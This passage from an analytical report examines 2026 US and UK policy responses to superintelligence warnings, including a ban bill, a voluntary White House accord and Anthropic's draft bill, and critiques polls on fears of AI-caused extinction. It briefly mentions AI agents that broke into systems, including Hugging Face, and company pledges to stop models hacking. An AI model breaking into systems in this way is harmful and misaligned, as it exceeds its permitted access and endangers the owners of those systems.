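Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 and 24 September. It combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Companies could not train or modify them until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could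 go to prison for up to 20 years.

The bill defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses people in most fields, or AI that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (Reason, 2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. Anyone asking a legislator for a ban needs an answer to this objection, because a definition good enough for an interview may be far too loose for a criminal law.

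The bill was still in committee in November. On 2 December, Sanders demanded on the Senate floor a pause and a ban, and wrote on X that AI's creators see a "significant chance of eliminating our species" (Phillips, 2026, in *Call Me A Radical*). He gave no probability, timeframe or conditions, and he attributed the view to AI's creators in general, though many of them reject it.

Sanders told his colleagues that voters had responded well to opposition to AI during the midterm campaign, which shows that he thought public opinion would help persuade other legislators. But public opinion may not have produced the bill, since he had travelled to Berkeley to question Yudkowsky and Soares before the September outcry.

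### The White House Accord

In September 2026, Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax", according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Later that month, on 29 September, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

The companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of oversight. These promises are voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor or testing method. Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

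In early December the White House announced that the companies would form the teams and hire auditors by 31 December, while minimum standards for the controls are due on 31 January 2027 (The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Auditors could therefore be in place a month before the standards they are supposed to check are set. A separate federal report on AI's risks and opportunities is due around the start of February.

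According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the signers wrote that companies should develop AI in a way that builds trust with customers and the public, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said the accord should give people more confidence. But the promises have more to do with the summer's break-ins than with Coxon's warning. Companies promise to stop their models from hacking into systems, and none of the four commitments mentions extinction or superintelligence that escapes control. Only the order of Trump's "hoax" remark and his signature is on record, so it is unknown whether the outcry changed his mind.

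### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had been circulating its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not have required outside evaluators to have a licence, and it would have let the government block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws.

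The outcry may have encouraged Anthropic to look for a law it could accept, but the company had supported AI legislation before September, so the timing is weak evidence. The influence of the later criticism, which came from a small group of informed critics, is better documented. Within days, Anthropic responded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Most of the people alarmed by Coxon's post had probably never heard of that clause.

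### Direct persuasion or public pressure

Campaigners disagree about whether to persuade officials first or to get the public to demand action. García Martínez favours going straight to legislators, because three employees can brief a large part of a parliament, answer each person's objections, and start before voters care. lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI's campaign with other British campaigns and ranked it among the fastest, but they counted peers and members of the devolved legislatures. Counting only MPs gives a different order. That count estimates ControlAI's MPs as half of its 93 signers at Westminster, who were split almost equally between the two houses.

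| Campaign | Main method | MPs | Months | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Private briefings | about 46 | 16 | 2.9 |
| Zero Hour (climate) | Pressure from constituents | 192 | about 66 | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | Public pressure | 87 | 12 | 7.3 |
| The Big Ask (climate) | Mass letter-writing | 412 | 42 | 9.8 |

The two fastest campaigns relied on the public. They also had large advantages, since voters already knew about climate change and the European Union, and signing the Big Ask's parliamentary motion committed an MP to little, so we can't tell from this comparison which method is better. But the Big Ask also got the law it wanted. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, the government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign began, and Parliament passed it in 2008.

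Public support does not turn into pressure on legislators by itself. Greenpeace collected 223,737 pledges from voters in 2023 and 2024, but these led to only 10,315 emails to candidates. ControlAI's British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza and the co-author credit with five to ten signatures.

Sanders wanted to use the election, saying in September that "Candidates have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). A public outcry can fade within weeks, before anyone has time to draft a sound bill and find sponsors for it. The British experience suggests drafting the bill and briefing legislators privately beforehand. When the public began to pay attention on 9 September, Sobel's bill already existed and dozens of MPs had heard the argument. This preparation helped, but it did not win over the government.

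### Asking for what is necessary or what is achievable

ControlAI's founder, Miotti, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down would do nothing about the danger of extinction, and that only a worldwide ban would address it. If he is right, a campaigner who asks for audits is using a politician's attention on something that can't work. Once the audits begin, the politician may also conclude that the problem is solved. The White House Accord carries this risk, since Trump can point to it whenever somebody asks for a law.

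The case for a smaller request is that legislators can pass it. Rules on reporting incidents would give governments information they lack, and a department that already inspects models could enforce a stricter law later. Miotti's claim that a slowdown achieves nothing is also too strong, because extra time would help if researchers used it to learn how to control such systems.

García Martínez advises campaigners to decide which parts of a proposal are essential and to compromise on minor ones. ControlAI began with the more achievable request, binding regulation, and later asked for a ban. The change lost it less support than one might expect. The statement calling for regulation had 93 signers at Westminster in May, and more than 70 members there asked for the ban in September, though they were not necessarily the same people.

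A campaigner can ask for both a ban and a smaller amendment if she is open about the difference. She could say, "I think we need an international ban. Meanwhile, this amendment would at least let you shut a system down in an emergency." Asking for the amendment while hiding her support for a ban is riskier, because legislators talk to each other. García Martínez warns that anyone who changes the message for each audience will lose their trust.

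### When the issue becomes partisan

Concern about AI crossed party lines before September. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed an October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. Polls found that more people supported a pause than opposed it.

The politics in Congress looked different by the end of the month. Progressive Democrats led the push for a ban, while Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Speaker Mike Johnson argued that a moratorium would give China the lead. According to Common Dreams, Senator Chris Van Hollen said AI "should not be a partisan issue" but also accused Trump of giving the industry a free hand in return for its support. The accusation may be true, but it makes it harder for a Republican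 to join him.

A campaign that depends on one party can lose much of its support in a single election. The Conservative Environment Network once had more than 130 MPs, and 49 remained after the Conservatives' defeat in 2024. In the United States, Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan may now advance a revised AI safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, without Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the original with her. In the same month, two Democrats and a Republican launched a House caucus on AI safety, which already has more than two dozen members.

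Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, but most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Without Republican votes or Trump's signature, a ban on superintelligence can't become federal law before 2029, however alarmed Democratic voters are.

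## Telling whether opinion changed

In October 2026, SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reviewed the September warnings and concluded from two polls that "the belief rose on cue". According to Android Central, YouGov surveyed 1,770 Americans for Yahoo between 23 and 27 October 2025, and 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. In a Public First survey for Politico in the week after Coxon's post, 63% saw at least a moderate risk of this.

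To support a claim like that, a pollster must have asked similar people the same question before and after the message. The difference must be too big to be chance, and there must be some reason to credit the message rather than other events in between. Comparing 53% with 63% doesn't meet the first condition, because the questions differ. Someone who sees a one-in-ten chance that AI destroys humanity would probably call that outcome unlikely, but could easily call the risk moderate. He would be counted in the 63% but not in the 53%, without having changed his mind.

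### Eight polls, eight questions

Other pollsters asked about the danger in their own ways, and their results appeared in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). Reuters and the polling company Ipsos ran two surveys, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent disaster* and CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. Before the outcry, the magazine The Argument had run its own survey, which Jain (2026) described in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

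| Poll | Dates | Americans surveyed | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | The risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% moderate, significant or almost certain |
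| CBS/YouGov | 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 adults | Whether AI will act on its own to harm people | Most are worried |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September 2026 | 1,277 adults | AI's impact on society | 39% negative |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026 | Adults | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 30 September–5 October 2026 | 3,526 registered voters | Whether AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | 62% yes |
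| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | Published 21 October 2026 | Adults | The risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% high |

The answer options can explain why the six results on human survival differ so much. If the results were a trend, belief in the danger would have halved between October 2025 and June 2026, more than doubled by mid-September, risen again by the end of the month and then fallen by more than half in three weeks. Nothing that happened in those months could explain such swings. Quinnipiac's question covers anything that future systems "could potentially" do, so people who take the idea at all seriously can say they are somewhat concerned. ABC's 33% includes only those who chose "high risk".

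The polls agree much better on strong answers. In Politico's survey, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity and 20% saw a significant risk, for a total of 37% without the "moderate" group. In Quinnipiac's, 38% were very concerned. Together with ABC's 33%, these figures suggest that somewhat more than a third of Americans took the danger very seriously in the autumn of 2026. The larger totals depend on how each pollster grouped the mild answers. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported Politico's 63%, so its headline describes even people who chose "moderate" as terrified.

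Questions about milder harms have the same problem. In ABC's poll, 57% said AI is bad for society and 42% said it is good, so almost everyone picked a side. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, only half did, with 39% calling AI's impact negative and 11% positive. ABC's higher negative figure is therefore not evidence that opinion became more negative in October.

Measured support for pausing or stopping AI development also varies with the options a poll offers, so supporters and opponents of a pause can both accurately quote polls in their favor. When Politico asked people to choose between pausing because AI is already good enough and continuing for the sake of its benefits, 48% chose to pause and 31% to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS found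 that very few people wanted to stop AI development altogether.

### A three-point rise

The September Reuters/Ipsos poll is more useful because Reuters and Ipsos had asked the question before. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (Reuters, 2026) reported that 39% of respondents thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August.

Each percentage comes from a sample, so the difference between them has a standard error, which measures how far it would typically stray from the truth by chance. If the August sample was about as large as September's:

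√(0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277 + 0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points

If opinion had not changed, two such polls would still differ by three points or more about 12% of the time. The usual 95% range for the real change extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured change, from a fall of about one point to a rise of about seven.

The margin of error that newspapers print applies to a single percentage, so it is too small for comparing two polls. Reuters gave it as three points, but the margin for a difference is about 1.4 times as large because both figures are uncertain. A change of three points is well within that larger margin.

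Opinion may still have changed. The best single estimate is a rise of three points, but the samples were too small to confirm it. Reuters and Ipsos would have needed about 4,100 people in each poll to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size.

"New high" is accurate, but it is weak evidence that opinion changed, since Reuters and Ipsos first asked the question in March. In a series of five polls with no real change, the latest has a one-in-five chance of being the highest. "Anxiety" also loosely describes an answer about society, because a person can think AI is bad for the country without feeling anxious about it.

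### Questions asked more than once

Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that comparable figures over several years are rare. YouGov has one of the few long series on extinction. Since April 2023 it has asked Americans how concerned they are about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The figures below come from YouGov (2023) for April 2023, YouGov for November 2023, MarketingProfs for 2024 and YouGov (2025) for the rest.

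| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

A writer could accurately report that concern rose by seven points in about half a year, starting in late 2024, or that it fell by three points in two years, starting in April 2023. Concern also didn't follow the warnings very closely. It fell after the Statement on AI Risk of May 2023 and rose again before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. The question's wording is another weakness, because some people will say how worrying the outcome would be and others how worried they are that it will happen.

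To measure change, pollsters must also ask about the same subject each time. In early 2026, YouGov asked whether people were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were. Adding that figure to the series on AI would wrongly show a small decline in concern.

According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. With only these two end points, nobody can tell how much of the rise among liberals came after 8 September, and Trump's enthusiasm for AI may have influenced them as much as any warning did.

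YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also shows a wide partisan gap, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks very serious. In Politico's poll, 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. The parties seem to differ more in how strongly they worry than in whether they worry.

Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), Gallup (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) have also repeated questions. The table combines their questions with the repeated questions from the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October.

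| Question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future (Reuters/Ipsos, voters) | About 62%, August 2025 | 62%, October 2026 |
| The government should not use AI to choose targets for military strikes (Reuters/Ipsos, voters) | 49%, August 2025 | 57%, October 2026 |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 50%, 2025 | 52%, June 2026 |
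| AI will reduce the number of US jobs over ten years (Gallup) | 73%, 2025 | 79%, 2026 |
| AI will reduce job opportunities (Quinnipiac) | 56%, April 2025 | 70%, March 2026 |

The top row is the best available test of the claim that belief rose in September. The share of voters who think AI could get out of control and endanger humankind was about the same as fourteen months earlier, even though the break-ins, Coxon's post and the companies' calls for a slowdown had happened in between. Opinion could have dipped and then recovered, but a large jump in September would require an equally large fall before it, and there is no sign of one. The same pollster recorded an eight-point change on military strikes, so its polls can detect a change in opinion.

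Some people may have gone from mildly to deeply worried, which a yes-or-no question would miss. The share of people who were worried also had limited room to grow. Gizmodo reported in 2023 that 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation, in a Reuters/Ipsos poll with different wording.

Similarly, Quinnipiac's September poll found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The September warnings reached a public that already largely agreed with them. In May 2026, 71% of Americans told YouGov that AI was developing too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

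Pew's longer series includes a real shift in opinion. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then rose to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. ChatGPT was spreading and the pause letter came out around the time of the rise, so even a 14-point change has no single obvious cause.

### Concern, priority and action

People can be concerned about AI without considering it important when they vote. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Since 25% thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two, only about 2% thought it was likely and put AI in their top two. Roughly two-thirds of the voters who put AI in their top two therefore had some other reason, perhaps their jobs or their electricity bills.

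Jain's title goes too far in saying that these voters "don't care". A voter whose top concerns are prices and health care may well rank AI third. The poll also predates the outcry. Salience is arguably what a big news story is most likely to change, so the same question is worth asking again.

SmarterArticles makes a similar argument from a March 2026 Gallup survey, in which 61% of Americans worried a great deal about health care and AI was not among the 16 problems listed. But respondents could only rate the listed problems, so the survey can't show where AI would have ranked.

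A survey answer may also reflect a weaker belief than it appears to. When YouGov asked about nine possible causes of human extinction, 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to cause it, 70% said so of nuclear weapons, 62% of an act of God and 25% of an alien invasion. Humanity can die out only once, so many of these people can't have meant "likely" as a forecaster would. Agreeing with a grim statement requires no sacrifice, so a pollster who wants to know how seriously people mean it has to ask what they would give up because of it.

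Actions are harder to fake than stated opinions. SmarterArticles cites a march in London on 28 February 2026, which drew about 300 people and which the campaign PauseAI called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. That turnout is good evidence that belief had not produced a mass movement by February. The essay also claims that behaviour failed to respond in September, but the march can't support this because it took place more than six months earlier.

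The essay also treats continued AI use by people who say AI may destroy humanity as a sign of what they really believe. In Yahoo's survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. But one person who gives up ChatGPT does nothing to reduce the danger, so people can keep using it and still sincerely believe that governments should slow the companies down. Frequent users may also be more worried. In YouGov's survey on the causes of extinction, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them.

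Election results are a poor measure of concern about AI. The Democrats won Congress in November 2026, but few voters had AI among their top issues in June, and a vote for a candidate reflects views on many issues. Campaign groups could get better evidence from their own records by comparing new members, donations and emails to representatives in the four weeks before and after 8 September. Web searches would show how long curiosity lasted, though some people search for a warning to mock it.

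### What else happened in September

Even a clear rise in concern would not show that Coxon caused it, because other events could also have affected opinion. Sanders and Casar had announced their bill on 3 September, five days before his post. Trump said on 11 September that he had no concerns about extinction. Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace on 12 September, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it. Public First began its interviews on 13 September. Data centres and the summer's break-ins were also still in the news.

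In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. A respondent who had become more worried could have been reacting to Coxon, to Amodei, to the agents that broke into Hugging Face or to an electricity bill. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports one change that has little to do with extinction. In an Associated Press poll, about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025.

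Interviewing the same people repeatedly would help. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania has done this. According to its *AI W38 Topline* (2026), 1,241 Americans took part in both its February–March and June–July surveys on AI, 93% of the earlier sample. If it asked them again after September, and 9% had switched to a negative view of AI while 6% had switched away from one, the net rise would be three points. That is the same rise as in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, but with a standard error of only about 1.4 points after allowing for the centre's weighting, so chance would be an unlikely explanation.

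Such a panel would still not separate the effect of Coxon's post from that of Amodei's essay. The researchers could ask people which they had seen, but people who follow AI news differ from people who don't. Coxon's post came four days before the essay, so timing might help if a pollster had asked the same question every day from 1 to 20 September.

Polls could also compare countries. The Ukrainian-language site Irtafax reports that Public First asked the same questions of more than 2,000 people in each of Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, France and the United States. Depending on the country, 55% to 65% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. If Public First had also asked in August, it could have checked whether opinion moved more where the story got more coverage. On 10 September, two days after the post, YouGov asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was a "realistic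 or unrealistic prospect". A single poll can't show a change, but asking again in the spring could show whether concern fades.

Randomised experiments like those on extinction headlines can isolate the effect of a message, but they can't reproduce a week in which everyone is talking about the same post. If a panel survey measures how opinion changed over a month like September, nobody can work out afterwards how much of the change was due to Coxon.

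### Distress, fatalism, distrust and violence

Warnings could also do harm, whether or not they persuade. People worry about four kinds in particular, and the evidence for each is thin.

**Distress.** Between 31 March and 2 April 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 Americans to pick all the words that described their feelings about advances in AI. They picked "cautious" (54%) and "concerned" (47%) much more often than "scared" (23%), "hopeful" (23%) or "overwhelmed" (14%). A substantial minority was therefore frightened months before Coxon's post, but the question covered every aspect of AI, so they may have been more worried about jobs than extinction. The question also didn't distinguish a passing fear from one that keeps people awake. Coxon told the BBC that colleagues were genuinely frightened and that some had looked at property in the countryside, but they had formed their views at work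 rather than from public warnings.

People who issue warnings can fairly reply that some fear is appropriate if the danger is real. But this doesn't excuse frightening people more than the evidence justifies or leaving them with nothing to do about the danger.

Landymore describes the 17% of Americans who think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity as "quite fatalistic". But people can expect a disaster without giving up, and those who expect this one may be the first to demand a ban. In Quinnipiac's poll, 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slow development, which people would hardly do if they thought nothing could help. The Oxford experiment on tone also supports this, since readers of the frightening article became slightly more willing to discuss the subject. Fatalism may still be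 a problem within the 17%, which Public First could check by seeing how many of them favoured a pause.

Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Statements that these companies are gambling with everyone's lives probably contributed to this, but a single figure can't show that they did, and people have other reasons for distrust. Politico's poll suggests that the distrust does not extend to the warnings. About half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of the danger really believe it, while 26% thought the warnings were a marketing stunt. Critics of the industry would add that distrust is an unwanted effect only if the companies deserve trust.

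Commentators have also linked warnings of doom to violence against AI companies and their staff. Someone who believes that a few people are about to kill everyone may conclude that anything is justified. Polls are almost useless for testing this link. If a warning reached 100 million people and drove one in ten million of them to violence, there would be ten attackers, too few for a survey to detect.

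Individual cases are also weak evidence. If an attacker quotes a warning about extinction, the warning gave him a justification, but without it he might have found a different cause and a different target. The link between warnings and violence is therefore plausible but unproven. The main objection to withholding warnings for this reason is that the same reasoning would forbid frank warnings about nuclear weapons or climate change, which could also provoke someone. Speakers can take the concern seriously and still give warnings if they condemn violence outright and offer frightened people something lawful and useful to do.
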